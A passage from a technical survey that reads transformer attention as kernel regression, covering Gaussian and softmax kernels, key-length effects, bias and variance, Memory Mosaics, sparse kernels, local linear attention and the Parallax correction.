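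### From one layer to a language model

The denoising experiments show that gradient descent can find the Hopfield form when the best answer is an average of the context vectors. Much of what a language model retrieves is not such an average. For example, the second head of an induction circuit matches a repeated token and returns the token that followed it, so sharing keys and values would give the wrong answer. Smart and colleagues cite Trockman and Kolter's observation that some trained transformer heads have both matrix products close to a scaled identity. Those heads are the natural place to look for denoising, although similar weights alone don't establish what a head does.

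The theory suggests a test that goes beyond the weights, because a head that removes noise well should spread its attention more when its query is less certain. Since β is fixed in a transformer, the head would have to do this by shortening uncertain queries. If its attention were equally sharp for clear and ambiguous queries, that would count against the denoising account. Alemanno proposes another measurement, the number of items that effectively share a head's weight, but notes that the theory doesn't yet cover learned query and key projections, so its thresholds can't be applied directly.

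These results also make the earlier capacity theorems less important. The theorem of Ramsauer and colleagues requires a separate fixed point for each stored pattern, but a denoising layer can give the best possible answer without any such fixed points. In Alemanno's simulation, the output was 96% correct with half the weight on the wrong archetypes, because their contributions cancelled. So a low weight on the right items doesn't by itself mean that retrieval has failed. The output also depends heavily on whether the values of the wrong items cancel or all pull it in the same direction.

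## Attention as kernel smoothing

Statisticians have long used averages in which the errors of many imperfect matches cancel. Suppose we have a scatter of points (x₁, y₁), …, (xₙ, yₙ), such as the heights and weights of n people, and want to predict y at a new x. Dive into Deep Learning's *Attention Pooling* starts with the crudest prediction, the plain average of all the yᵢ, which ignores x. In 1964 Nadaraya and Watson each proposed giving more weight to the points near x:

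prediction at x = Σᵢ K(x − xᵢ) yᵢ / Σⱼ K(x − xⱼ)

The function K, called the kernel, is often the Gaussian K(u) = exp(−|u|²/2h²), where h is the bandwidth. A person whose height differs from x by 2h then counts 14% as much as one whose height is exactly x. The method doesn't assume that the points follow a line or any other fixed shape. At each x it finds the constant c that minimises Σᵢ K(x − xᵢ)(yᵢ − c)², and that constant is the weighted average above. *Local Linear Attention* (Zuo, Yin and colleagues, 2025) replaces the constant with a line.

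### From the Gaussian to the softmax

In attention, the keys are the xᵢ, the values are the yᵢ and the query is the new x. Expanding the squared distance, as in the denoising derivation, splits the Gaussian weight of key i into three factors:

exp(−|q − kᵢ|²/2h²) = exp(−|q|²/2h²) · exp(q·kᵢ/h²) · exp(−|kᵢ|²/2h²)

The first factor always cancels, and the third cancels if all keys have the same length, which leaves the softmax of q·kᵢ/h². Standard attention divides the dot products by √d, so h² = √d and the bandwidth is d^(1/4), as *Sparse Attention as Compact Kernel Regression* notes.

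For a head with 64 entries per key, the bandwidth is about 2.8, which may be wide or narrow depending on how long the vectors are. If their entries are about 1 in size, two unrelated vectors are typically 11.3 apart, or four bandwidths, so the smoother is quite selective. If queries and keys have length one, they are at most 2 apart, and the nearest possible key gets only 1.28 times the weight of the farthest. A model that scales its vectors to length one therefore needs an extra factor to sharpen the weights.

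### What the length of a key does

Trained keys do not all have the same length, so the match leaves something over. Solving the equation above for the attention weight gives

exp(q·k/√d) = exp(−|q − k|²/2√d) · exp(|q|²/2√d) · exp(|k|²/2√d)

The query's factor still cancels, but the key's does not, so of two keys at the same distance from the query, attention gives more weight to the longer one. With β = 1, take the query (1, 0) and the keys (1, 0) and (2, 1). A Gaussian smoother gives 73% of the weight to the first key, which equals the query, while softmax attention gives 73% to the second.

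*Toward a Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Attention* interprets the extra factor as a Bayesian prior. The Gaussian gives the likelihood of the query if key i were its source, and the prior probability of source i is proportional to exp(|kᵢ|²/2√d), so the attention weights are exactly the posterior probabilities. If all keys have the same length, the prior is uniform. This interpretation is valid, but the prior is chosen to make the two formulas agree, so it gives no independent reason to expect long keys to matter.

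How much the key lengths matter also depends on the choice of origin. Serret and Grigori (2026) point out in *Kernel-based Interpolatory Methods for Context Compression of Attention Mechanisms* that adding the same vector to every key adds the same amount to all of a query's logits, which leaves attention unchanged. But it does change the key lengths. In the example, subtracting (1.5, 0.5) from both keys makes them equally long, and attention becomes an exact Gaussian smoother in which the second key is nearer to the query.

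A more general trick works for any number of keys. If each key gets an extra entry of √(M² − |k|²), where M is the length of the longest key, and each query gets a zero there, the dot products don't change and all keys have length M. Every softmax head is therefore an exact Gaussian smoother in d + 1 dimensions. Unequal key lengths rule out only the simplest version of the kernel reading, in which closeness means distance between the head's original queries and keys.

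Measurements rule out equal key lengths as an exact description. *All Routes Lead to Collapse* (2026) found that the standard deviation of key lengths was at least 11.4% of the mean in every layer of nine trained models, compared with at most 8.8% for random Gaussian keys. Because each key's factor is exponential in its squared length, modest differences in length produce large differences in the factor. In a 64-entry head with an average key length of 8 and a standard deviation of 11.4% of that average, a key one standard deviation above the average has about six times the factor of a key one standard deviation below. Serret and Grigori report that the factors can span several orders of magnitude.

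*Sparse Attention as a Range Searching Problem* (2026) found that key lengths vary widely within the layers of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, while *KeyDiff* (2025) reports that most keys in a head have similar lengths. These results can both be right, because the first pools all the heads in a layer. Differences in length between heads don't affect the attention weights within a head. According to *On the Invariants of Softmax Attention* (2026), normalisation earlier in the layer controls the average key length but doesn't stop the longest key from growing as the text gets longer.

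In practice the longest keys often don't get the most attention. *A Simple and Effective L_2 Norm-Based Strategy for KV Cache Compression* (2024) found many heads in which the shortest keys got the most. These keys had a few large entries and pointed in a direction that suited a wide range of queries, and zeroing those entries changed the attention maps considerably. *KeyDiff* gives a similar explanation for attention sinks, whose keys are often short but closely aligned with the queries. This fits the formula, because a long key that points away from the query is also far from it, and the distance lowers its weight more than the length raises it.

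### What normalizing queries and keys changes

Some models use QK normalization, which rescales every query and key to a fixed length. This removes the leftover factor, so the Gaussian match becomes exact in the head's own space. On a sphere, the Gaussian weight depends only on the angle between query and key and is called a von Mises-Fisher weight. *Bridging Associative Memory and Probabilistic Modeling* (Schaeffer, Zahedi and colleagues, 2024) uses a mixture of these weights to describe normalization followed by attention as approximate clustering on a sphere.

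QK normalization is mainly used to stop logits from growing too large during training. *Large Language Models without QK-Normalization* (2026) explains that it has the drawback of suppressing both the length of a query, which sets how sharply the query attends, and the length of a key, which sets how strongly other tokens' queries weigh that key.

A head with keys of length one and a query of length r has a squared bandwidth of √d/r. Fixing the keys' lengths makes the smoother exactly Gaussian. Fixing the queries' lengths as well forces every query to use the same bandwidth, so a denoising head could not adapt to uncertain queries. *QUEST* (2026) fixes only the keys' lengths. It reports that normalizing both queries and keys makes large models stable to train but gives worse results than standard attention on smaller ones.

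Some tasks need an exact Gaussian smoother over the token vectors themselves, but a head can't produce one from linear query and key maps alone. *DiScoFormer* (2025) shows that the missing term, −|x|²/2h², is quadratic in the key's token x, and that adding each token vector's squared length as an extra input supplies it. In *Can a Transformer Represent a Kalman Filter?*, Goel and Bartlett (2023) similarly feed the head all products of pairs of entries, then choose weights by hand so that one attention layer approximates the Kalman filter, a standard method for tracking a moving system from noisy observations. Their theorem shows that attention can represent this approximation, but doesn't establish that training would find it.

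### Two meanings of "kernel"

In smoothing, a kernel is just a weight. It should not be negative, and it usually falls with distance. In "kernel methods" such as support vector machines, a kernel is an inner product in disguise. There must be a feature map φ, possibly with infinitely many entries, such that k(x, y) = φ(x)·φ(y). This requires two things:

k(x, y) = k(y, x), and Σᵢⱼ cᵢcⱼ k(xᵢ, xⱼ) ≥ 0 for all points xᵢ and numbers cᵢ

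The sum can't be negative because it is the squared length of Σᵢ cᵢφ(xᵢ). A kernel that meets both conditions is positive semidefinite.

Neither meaning implies the other. A weight that is 1 for points less than 1 apart and 0 otherwise is a good smoothing kernel, but it is not positive semidefinite, because for the points 0, 0.8 and 1.6 with c = (1, −1, 1), the sum is 3 − 4 = −1. *Sparse Attention as Compact Kernel Regression* links kernels that reach zero in this way to sparse forms of attention. The plain dot product is positive semidefinite, but it can be negative, so it makes a poor smoothing weight.

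The softmax kernel exp(x·y/√d) qualifies in both senses if x and y come from the same space, which *Skyformer* (2021) proves by relating the kernel to a Gaussian. The kernel has infinitely many features because they come from the power series of the exponential, which contains all powers of the dot product. The length of a key's feature vector is exp(|k|²/2√d), which is the same as the leftover factor.

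Serret and Grigori use the inner-product meaning to compress the set of keys. They write attention as the ratio of two linear functions of φ(q), then look for a small set of keys whose features can stand in for the rest. On Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, their best method kept 87.1% of the full model's score on a set of long-text tasks at a compression setting of 25%. A smaller error in the attention output did not always lead to a better score.

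### Why the kernel is asymmetric

A head doesn't compare two tokens in the same space. It passes token t through the query matrix and token s through the key matrix, so as a function of the tokens the kernel is

κ(t, s) = exp((W_Q t)·(W_K s)/√d)

Swapping t and s generally changes κ(t, s), so the symmetry condition fails. The second condition can fail even when the first holds. For example, if tokens are single numbers, W_Q is 1 and W_K is −1, then κ(t, s) = exp(−ts). For the tokens 0 and 1 with c = (1, −1), the sum is 1 − 2 + 0.37 = −0.63. Here token 1 gives more weight to token 0 than to itself, so calling κ a "similarity" is misleading.

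Wright and Gonzalez (2021), in *Transformers are Deep Infinite-Dimensional Non-Mercer Binary Kernel Machines*, built a theory for this case. They replace the single feature space with two, one for tokens acting as queries and one for tokens acting as keys. They also point out that classical methods normally fix the kernel before seeing the data, whereas a transformer learns the kernel by learning W_Q and W_K.

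Their approximation theorem shows that this version of the kernel reading excludes little. If two-layer networks compute the queries and keys, then with enough hidden units and enough entries per key, q·k can come arbitrarily close to any continuous function of the two tokens. Any continuous pattern of logits therefore counts as a kernel. A real head is more limited because it computes its queries and keys with linear maps and has a fixed number of entries per key, but these limits come from the architecture, not from the idea of a kernel.

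The smoothing formula only needs non-negative weights, so the asymmetry doesn't affect it. But an asymmetric kernel loses useful properties of positive semidefinite kernels, such as the guarantee that standard training problems have no misleading local optima. Saponati and colleagues measured near-zero symmetry scores in most decoders, which suggests that asymmetry is normal in language models.

### Bias and variance

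Smoothing theory yields predictions that do not follow from the formula alone. Zuo and colleagues state them for n independent pairs (x, y) in which y equals f(x) plus noise, where f is an unknown, reasonably smooth function. A wider bandwidth averages out more of the noise, which lowers the variance, but blurs the shape of f, which raises the bias.

For example, suppose we measure f(x) = x² at 100 evenly spaced points per unit of x, with noise of standard deviation 0.5. Far from the ends of the data, a Gaussian smoother with bandwidth h overestimates f by h² on average.

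| Bandwidth h | Bias | Standard deviation from noise | Typical total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.0004 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| 0.18 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.07 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.04 | 0.25 |

The best bandwidth is about 0.18. With 100 times as many measurements, it falls to about 0.07 and the typical error to about 0.01.

Alemanno's window of β illustrates this trade-off, with too much bias below it and too much noise above it. In that simulation, as in the denoising task of Smart and colleagues, a true answer exists independently of the network. Inside a language model there is usually no such f, because training shapes the values together with the keys, so the values aren't noisy measurements of anything fixed in advance.

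The function f from keys to values doesn't have to be smooth. In associative recall, two very similar keys can have unrelated values, and averaging those values only adds bias. Training can reduce this problem by moving such keys apart, whereas the inputs in ordinary kernel regression are fixed by the data.

Even when a true answer exists, a small squared error at the head may not be useful to the rest of the network. *Toward a Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Attention* gives the example of two equally likely values, −1 and 1. If the head outputs their average, 0, a later step that squares its input returns 0, although both values square to 1.

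### Bias at the edge

Near the edge of the data, all of a query's neighbours lie on one side. If y = x and the measurements run from 0 to 1, a smoother with bandwidth h = 0.1 has no bias at the midpoint, but at x = 0 it predicts about 0.08 instead of 0. Halving the bandwidth halves this error but quarters the bias from curvature.

Zuo and colleagues expect edge bias to be more common in high dimensions and when a model predicts text from left to right. The geometry of trained heads seems to make it almost universal. *KeyDiff* found that most keys in a head point in roughly the same direction, that most logits are small and usually negative, and that the keys farthest in angle from the average key are the ones aligned with the average query. A typical query therefore lies outside the main cloud of keys, where a statistician would be reluctant to predict anything.

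Kernel smoothing theory assumes that queries come from the same distribution as keys and that the kernel is fixed. A trained attention head learns separate maps for queries and keys, so it can place queries outside the region the keys occupy because doing so singles out a few keys. There is no true value at such a query's location to compare the output with, so the output isn't necessarily badly wrong.

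### The curse of dimensionality

In d dimensions, the number of keys within a bandwidth of the query is proportional to nhᵈ, so the variance is proportional to 1/(nhᵈ). The edge is a strip of width about h in which the bias is also about h, so it contributes about h³ to the average squared error. Balancing the variance against this edge error gives a best bandwidth proportional to n^(−1/(d+3)) and a squared error proportional to n^(−3/(d+3)).

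Halving a kernel smoother's squared error takes 2.5 times as many keys in one dimension and about 5 million times as many in 64 dimensions. If attention heads were fixed smoothers of arbitrary smooth functions in 64 dimensions, an extra page of context would almost never help.

The assumption of a fixed kernel fails here. *Supervised Learning with In-Context Prediction* (2025) notes that the Nadaraya-Watson method uses only the geometric distance between inputs, whereas attention learns its measure of similarity from the responses. If the answer depends on only one of 64 directions, training can shrink the other 63, which leaves a one-dimensional problem. *All Routes Lead to Collapse* also found that trained keys occupy far fewer dimensions than their heads provide. With 8 effective dimensions, halving the error would take about 13 times as many keys.

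The same formula gives the amount by which the bandwidth h should shrink as a text grows, and the kernel reading requires a smaller change in β than the lookup reading. In 64 dimensions, going from 1,000 keys to a million should reduce h by only 10%, which means raising β by 23%. Under the margin rule, β must rise by 76% over the same range to keep 0.9 of the weight on one target, if the gap in dot products stays fixed. Standard attention leaves β unchanged, though some models scale their logits with the logarithm of the text length.

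The comparison assumes independent samples, but tokens are far from independent. Words and passages repeat, and after the first layer each key contains information from earlier tokens. A second copy of a paragraph doubles the number of keys without adding evidence, so the variance doesn't fall as the theory predicts. The smoothing theory's prediction also depends largely on the number of effective dimensions. With 8, β should rise 3.5-fold instead of by 23%.

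### Outputs stay within the range of the values

Because the weights are non-negative and sum to one, the output lies in the convex hull of the values, the smallest region without dents or holes that contains them all. If the keys 1, 2, 3 and 4 have the values 1, 2, 3 and 4, no query can produce an output of 5, whereas a straight line through these points would predict 5 for a query of 5.

The output of every softmax head lies in the convex hull of its value vectors, with no assumptions about samples, smoothness or kernels. This doesn't hold for a layer, because the output matrices can subtract one head from another. Suppose two heads smooth the curve x² with bandwidths h and √2·h, and the layer subtracts the second output from twice the first. The heads' biases are h² and 2h², so they cancel exactly in the layer's output, which can lie outside the hull.

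### Early tests of different kernels

In the most direct early test of the kernel reading, Tsai and colleagues trained transformers with other kernels in 2019 to translate German into English and to predict Wikipedia text. They scored translation by BLEU, which measures overlap with reference translations (higher is better), and text prediction by perplexity (lower is better). They trained each model from five random starts and changed only the attention. "Shared" in the table means that queries and keys used the same matrix, which makes the kernel symmetric in the tokens' content.

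| Kernel | BLEU, separate matrices | BLEU, shared | Perplexity, separate matrices | Perplexity, shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, q·k | did not converge | did not converge | did not converge | did not converge |
| Quadratic, (q·k)² | 32.72 | 32.43 | 25.91 | 26.25 |
| Exponential (standard attention) | 33.98 | 33.78 | 24.10 | 24.01 |
| Gaussian | 34.26 | 34.14 | 24.13 | 24.21 |

Tsai and colleagues attribute the linear kernel's failure to its negative values, which a kernel smoother does not allow. Negative weights cause a problem when the model divides by the sum of the weights, because they can bring that sum close to zero. Linear attention without that division trained well in the denoising experiments.

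The last two rows compare the exponential kernel, which has the leftover length factor, with the Gaussian, which does not. The differences are very small and go in opposite directions on the two tasks. Wright and Gonzalez found much the same on two translation datasets, where the Gaussian scored 30.3 and 35.6 BLEU and the exponential 30.4 and 35.1. So models of this size can do without the factor if they are trained without it, but a model trained with it may still use it. Sharing one matrix also reduced performance very little.

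How the kernel handled position mattered much more, at least for predicting text.

| Treatment of position | BLEU | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Added to the token's vector, as in the original transformer | 33.98 | 30.97 |
| Learned table indexed by the distance between tokens | 34.12 | 27.56 |
| Separate position kernel, asymmetric (from Transformer-XL, a 2019 model) | 33.62 | 24.10 |
| Separate position kernel, symmetric (Tsai and colleagues) | 34.71 | 24.28 |
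| No position information | 14.47 | 30.92 |

The two models with a separate position kernel multiply it by a content kernel, so a token gets much weight only if it scores reasonably well on both. The symmetric version uses a third fewer attention parameters than the Transformer-XL version.

In text prediction, the model did about as well without position information as it did with position added to the token's vector. It could work without this information because the causal mask limits each position to a different set of earlier tokens, which reveals something about their order. In the translation model, removing position information only from the part with a causal mask lowered BLEU by just 0.2. Removing it from the values while keeping it in the queries and keys gave slightly better results in all eight comparisons.

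Wright and Gonzalez went further and tried giving more weight to keys farther from the query. This did badly on translation, scoring 19.5 and 28.4 BLEU, but classified film reviews as positive or negative with 76.8% accuracy, compared with 76.7% for standard attention. The review task is simpler and may depend little on attention. The network also learns its own queries and keys, so it can place the useful keys far from the query.

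## Networks built as explicit kernel regressors

An ordinary transformer can adapt its queries and keys to almost any kernel, so building a network whose attention has to be kernel regression is a stronger test of the kernel interpretation. If attention works because it is kernel regression, such a network should perform about as well as a transformer, and using a better statistical estimator should improve it.

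### Memory Mosaics

In *Memory Mosaics* (Zhang, Nolte and colleagues, 2024), memory units take the place of attention heads. A unit computes one vector per token, which acts as the query at that position and as a stored key from then on. This vector is a fading average over the recent tokens, rescaled to length one, so the softmax weights are exactly Gaussian and a learned β sets the bandwidth. The value depends on the next token as well as the current one. At position T the next token is still unknown, so the sum has to stop at T − 1:

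output at T = Σ exp(β k_T·kₜ) vₜ / Σ exp(β k_T·kₜ), with both sums over t < T

Once the next token arrives, the unit stores the pair (k_T, v_T). It uses no position encoding.

Each unit finds earlier places in the text where the preceding text was similar and averages what came next. Unlike in an ordinary head, the values are observations of something outside the unit, the upcoming text, and queries and keys come from the same distribution. If a text contains "Ada Lovelace" and later "Ada", the second "Ada" matches the first, whose value already includes "Lovelace". One layer of a mosaic can therefore do what an ordinary transformer needs a two-layer induction circuit to do.

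Zhang and colleagues used a toy problem to show how training divides work among several units. Three moons orbit a planet with different periods, and a network has to predict their positions from past observations. If the periods are 5, 7 and 9 days, the combined positions repeat only every 315 days, so a single table takes that long to fill, while separate tables for each moon are all complete after 9 days. The researchers trained two networks, each with 54 parameters, and tested them on periods that were not in the training data. The network with one large unit became accurate only after the whole system had completed a cycle. In the network with three small units, the error dropped each time another moon completed an orbit, so training had given each unit its own moon. This partly avoids the curse of dimensionality, since several regressions in few dimensions replace one in many. The researchers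 only conjecture that something similar happens in standard transformers.

They also trained mosaics the size of GPT-2 small on simple children's stories. With one layer, the mosaic predicted text slightly better than a transformer, and with 8 or more layers the two were indistinguishable. When the story-trained models were tested on encyclopedia articles in simple English, the mosaic predicted the text clearly better after about the first 50 tokens.

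In another test, RegBench, a model sees 10 to 20 strings from a random artificial language and must predict the last token of a new string. Zhang and colleagues report that mosaics beat every earlier architecture on it. *Sparse Attention as Compact Kernel Regression* repeated the comparison and found that the mosaic had an advantage mainly when training data were scarce. The mosaic scored 93.9% and the transformer 54.5% with 1,000 training examples, 93.7% and 92.4% with 2,500, and 95.4% and 95.5% with 40,000.

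### Mosaics with ten billion parameters

Zhang and Bottou (2025), in *Memory Mosaics at scale*, trained a mosaic with 9.9 billion parameters on a trillion tokens and compared it with a Llama-style transformer of 8.8 billion. They changed the design in several ways. The bandwidth now shrinks as the number n of stored pairs grows, according to

β = β₁nᵃ + β₀, where training sets β₀, β₁ and an exponent a between 0 and 1

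The formula comes from smoothing theory, in which β should grow like n^(2/(p+4)) for n keys in p dimensions. With 128-dimensional keys, β would rise by only 3% between 4,096 and 32,768 tokens. With an exponent close to 1, it would rise almost eightfold, so the theory gives the form of the schedule but hardly restricts how much β grows.

The fading average that produces the keys now depends on the content, so extra punctuation inside a phrase doesn't have to change its key. Each layer also has two memories, one for the last 256 tokens and one that skips the most recent 64. Ordinary feed-forward layers replace the learned key-value memories of the first version.

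The table gives average scores in percent. In the long-text tests, which come from the RULER benchmark, a question follows a series of unrelated articles, one of which contains the answer. All three models had further training on texts of 32,768 tokens.

| Test | Transformer, 1 trillion tokens | Transformer, 8 trillion tokens | Mosaic, 1 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 standard benchmarks | 52.2 | not reported | 52.2 |
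| Questions on about 4,000 tokens of text | 51.2 | 59.2 | 58.9 |
| Questions on about 32,000 tokens of text | 41.1 | 46.9 | 53.4 |

The tie in the first row is weak evidence about long-range retrieval. When Zhang and Bottou removed the long-range memory after training, the average on 13 of the 19 benchmarks fell only from 56.8 to 56.6. The average on the other six fell from 42.1 to 34.9, and the score on the questions about 32,000 tokens of text fell from 53.4 to 20.2.

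The mosaic also beat the transformer by more than 10 percentage points at learning to classify sentences from examples in the prompt. Its accuracy rose as the prompt included more examples, while the transformer's often fell. The transformer with eight times the training data caught up when the labels were meaningful words such as "happy", but not when they were arbitrary names such as "class 1".

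It is hard to credit these gains to kernel regression in particular, because the mosaic has about 12% more parameters and also differs from the transformer in its keys, values, treatment of position and split memory. The way it builds keys could matter a great deal. In *Test-time regression*, Wang, Shi and Fox (2025) cite evidence that mixing a few preceding tokens into each position before attention also improves ordinary transformers, which then don't have to use an early layer to do this. However, Zhang and Bottou reused training settings tuned for transformers, so the mosaic may not have reached its best performance.

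The tie on standard benchmarks is still good evidence that exact Gaussian smoothing is sufficient for a language model of this size. It also shows that such a model doesn't need separate queries and keys or explicit position encoding. It doesn't show that ordinary transformers compute the same thing. A mosaic uses one matrix for both queries and keys, which would give it a symmetry score of 1 on Saponati and colleagues' measure, while most of the decoders they measured scored close to 0. Ordinary training evidently doesn't produce this symmetry, even if the models predict text equally well.

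### Kernels that reach zero

Statisticians often use kernels with bounded support, which, unlike a Gaussian, give zero weight to points beyond a certain distance. The best known is the Epanechnikov kernel, which gives a key at distance u from the query the weight 1 − u²/h² if u < h, and zero otherwise. In large samples it has the lowest average squared error of any non-negative kernel, although in one dimension a Gaussian needs only about 5% more data to match it.

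*Sparse Attention as Compact Kernel Regression* connects this kernel to sparsemax, the sparse alternative to the softmax from the Hopfield literature. If queries and keys have length one, then u² = 2 − 2q·k, and the weight becomes

1 − u²/h² = (2/βh²) · (β q·k − τ), where τ = β(1 − h²/2)

The factor in front is the same for every key, so it cancels when the weights are divided by their sum. What remains is each logit minus a threshold τ, with negative results set to zero. With a fixed h, this is attention with a normalized ReLU. One can instead choose h separately for each query, so that the remaining numbers already sum to one. That is the definition of sparsemax, which is therefore Epanechnikov smoothing with the bandwidth

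h = √(2 − 2τ/β)

In the three-key example at β = 1, the threshold is 0 and the bandwidth is √2, which is the distance from the query to item 2. Storing a second copy of item 1 narrows the bandwidth to 1. So where keys are dense, sparsemax averages over a smaller region, whereas the large mosaic's schedule depends only on the number of keys.

The same argument works for the whole family of kernels (1 − u²/h²)ʳ, cut off at zero, which correspond to α-entmax with α = 1 + 1/r. Sparsemax is the case r = 1. The cases r = 2 and r = 3 are the biweight and triweight kernels, which fall to zero more gently. As r goes to infinity, the kernel becomes Gaussian and α-entmax becomes softmax. Keeping only the k largest softmax weights is also kernel regression, with a Gaussian kernel cut off at the k nearest keys.

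If the bandwidth is fixed, there may be no keys within it, which leaves zero divided by zero. The paper's own proposal, ReLUmax, avoids this by keeping every key whose score is within a set margin of the highest score.

The experiments used these kernels in small Memory Mosaics. On the children's stories, the sparse kernels with adaptive bandwidths predicted text better than the Gaussian at 1 and 8 layers, but the difference was nearly gone at 12 layers. On RegBench, they stayed within about one percentage point of the Gaussian at every amount of training data. The fixed-bandwidth Epanechnikov kernel was clearly worse, scoring 84.3% with 1,000 training examples. A plain average of the 16 nearest keys never exceeded 86.5%.

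Differences were much larger on texts longer than those in training. In one task, models learned to recall associations between groups of several tokens from sequences of length 64, and were then tested on sequences up to 64 times as long. The table shows the share of exactly correct answers, averaged over three training runs.

| Kernel | Length 64 | 4 times longer | 16 times longer | 64 times longer |
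|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, 32 nearest keys only | 99% | 93% | 68% | 5% |
| Epanechnikov, fixed bandwidth | 100% | 89% | 44% | 31% |
| Biweight, adaptive (1.5-entmax) | 100% | 99% | 75% | 23% |
| Triweight, adaptive (4/3-entmax) | 100% | 99% | 89% | 25% |

The full Gaussian kernel also got 93% at four times the training length, where an ordinary transformer got 99%, so exact kernel regression gave no advantage there. The fixed bandwidth has the best average in the last column, but only because one of its three runs scored 94%. On a sequence-reversal task, no kernel averaged more than about 30%, even at 1.5 times the training length.

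The choice of kernel therefore seems to matter little for predicting familiar kinds of text, as smoothing theory would suggest. It seems to matter much more for long inputs, where dilution is the more likely explanation. All these models had fewer than a billion parameters.

### Every layer as a regression

Kernel smoothing is only one way to fit values to keys. Wang and colleagues describe a much wider range of layers in the same terms. For each query, the layer chooses a function m that makes

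Σᵢ γᵢ |vᵢ − m(kᵢ)|²

small, and then outputs m(q). They call this test-time regression, because the fitting happens afresh for each text, while the model is running. A layer is defined by its weights γᵢ, the functions it allows, and the way it looks for the best one.

| Layer | Weights | Functions | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear attention | Equal | Linear | One gradient step from zero |
| Mamba-2 | Fading with age | Linear | One gradient step from zero |
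| DeltaNet | Equal | Linear | One gradient step for each new token |
| MesaNet | Equal | Linear | Exact solution, with a penalty on large slopes |
| Softmax attention with normalized queries and keys | Closeness to the query | Constant | Exact solution |
| Local linear attention | Closeness to the query | Linear around the query | Exact solution, with a penalty on large slopes |

The scheme explains a weakness of linear attention. If the rows of K and V are the keys and values, the least-squares linear map from keys to values is VᵀK(KᵀK)⁻¹. Linear attention omits the inverse and uses VᵀK, which is correct only if the keys are at right angles to one another and have length one. Wang and colleagues tested this on associative recall with a single layer and 64-dimensional keys. Linear attention could recall 64 pairs but not 128, because 128 keys can't all be at right angles in 64 dimensions.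 The exact least-squares solution also recalled 128 pairs, regardless of sequence length.

Describing softmax attention as test-time regression rules out almost nothing, however, because any weighted average, even one computed by an untrained head, solves a regression of this kind. The useful part of the framework is the prediction that a better regression method will make a better layer.

### Fitting a line instead of a constant

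For each query q, the local linear attention of Zuo and colleagues finds the b and W that minimize

Σᵢ wᵢ |vᵢ − b − W(kᵢ − q)|² + λ|W|²

where wᵢ is the usual exponential weight, and returns b, the height of the line at the query. The penalty λ keeps the slopes W from becoming extreme when few keys are near. A very large λ forces the slopes to zero and gives back softmax attention, and a very wide bandwidth gives a single linear fit to the whole context, much like MesaNet's.

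In the earlier example with keys and values both running from 1 to 4, a local linear fit without a penalty returns 5 for the query 5, which no softmax head could do. With a very wide bandwidth, the weights on the four values are −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1. Because weights can be negative, the output can lie outside the convex hull of the values. Negative weights also let the fit remove the smoother's error at the edge of the data when the true relation is a straight line.

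Zuo and colleagues prove that, for a function that is steep at the edge, the squared error then falls at least as fast as n^(−4/(d+4)), compared with n^(−3/(d+3)) for the smoother. At these rates, halving the error in 8 dimensions takes 8 times as many keys instead of 13 times. In 64 dimensions it takes about 130,000 times as many instead of 5 million, so the curse of dimensionality remains. The proof assumes independent samples, as does the theory it extends.

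Each query needs its own system of d linear equations, and storing all these systems would take memory proportional to nd². The method instead solves them step by step without storing them in full. This reduces memory to nd, the same as for softmax attention, but still takes much more computation.

The first experiment compared untrained single layers on sequences of 1,024 pairs, in which the linear relation between keys and values changed from one segment to the next. Local linear attention kept improving within each segment, while softmax attention did not improve with more data. MesaNet did better in the first segment but couldn't adapt after the relation changed. The data suits local linear attention almost perfectly, since the relation within each segment is linear.

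Small trained models gave similar results when they had to infer such relations from a prompt. Local linear attention was also the most accurate on associative recall. This is more surprising, because the values there are arbitrary tokens with no smooth relation to the keys. On a task of following a series of swaps, it only matched softmax attention. The researchers did not train a language model with it.

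### A learned correction in language models

Zuo, Pai and colleagues (2026), in *Parallax*, explain why the exact method was impractical for language models. The solver moves too much data and is unstable at the low numerical precision of modern training, and a penalty large enough to stabilize it turns the layer back into softmax attention. They start from another way of writing the local linear output:

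output = softmax output − (1 + η) Cρ

Here C is the covariance between values and keys under the attention weights, and ρ is a vector that comes from solving the regression. The number η is never negative and grows as the query moves away from the centre of the keys, so the correction is stronger near the edge. Parallax replaces ρ with a learned linear function of the current token's vector. It also sets η to zero, because with a learned ρ the factor 1 + η could become infinite or change sign.

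The models with 0.6 billion parameters were trained on 79 billion tokens, and those with 1.7 billion parameters on 157 billion. AdamW is the usual training algorithm for language models, and Muon is a newer one that makes each update to a weight matrix equally large in all directions. Accuracy is the average over nine tests.

| Size and optimizer | Model | WikiText perplexity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
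| 0.6B, AdamW | Transformer | 25.30 | 52.6% |
| 0.6B, AdamW | Parallax | 25.01 | 52.7% |
| 0.6B, Muon | Transformer | 23.43 | 54.5% |
| 0.6B, Muon | Transformer with as many parameters as Parallax | 23.36 | 54.9% |
| 0.6B, Muon | Parallax with no more attention computation than the transformer | 22.49 | 55.8% |
| 0.6B, Muon | Parallax | 22.25 | 56.0% |
| 1.7B, Muon | Transformer | 18.11 | 61.4% |
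| 1.7B, Muon | Parallax | 17.08 | 62.5% |

The gain is clear with Muon, and extra parameters or attention computation don't explain it. It mostly disappears with AdamW, and accuracy fell from 52.3% to 51.5% under a different learning-rate schedule. In another experiment, a gate was added that could reduce the correction. Training with Muon opened the gate, while training with AdamW reduced it to about 0.26 and produced models no better than a transformer.

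The name "local linear" makes these results look like stronger evidence for the kernel reading than they are. Parallax no longer solves a regression, and it drops the factor that strengthened the correction at the edge, even though correcting at the edge was the original reason for fitting a line. In the deepest layers of the Muon models, the correction was more than eight times as large as the softmax output it was meant to correct. Giving attention access to the covariance between keys and values clearly helped, but there is no sign that it did so by making the head a more accurate estimator.

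## Memories of fixed size against memories that grow

Softmax attention keeps every key and value, so its memory grows with the text. Linear attention, the simplest of the regression layers above, adds all its key-value pairs into one matrix of fixed size. Theoretical estimates of how many items the two can hold differ widely. This is one of the few cases where viewing attention as a memory gives numerical predictions that could be tested on trained models.

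### How attention becomes a matrix

Suppose the kernel is an inner product of features, κ(q, k) = φ(q)·φ(k), and φ has finitely many entries. The query's features can then move outside the sum over items:

Σᵢ (φ(kᵢ)·φ(q)) vᵢ = (Σᵢ vᵢφ(kᵢ)ᵀ) φ(q) = S φ(q)

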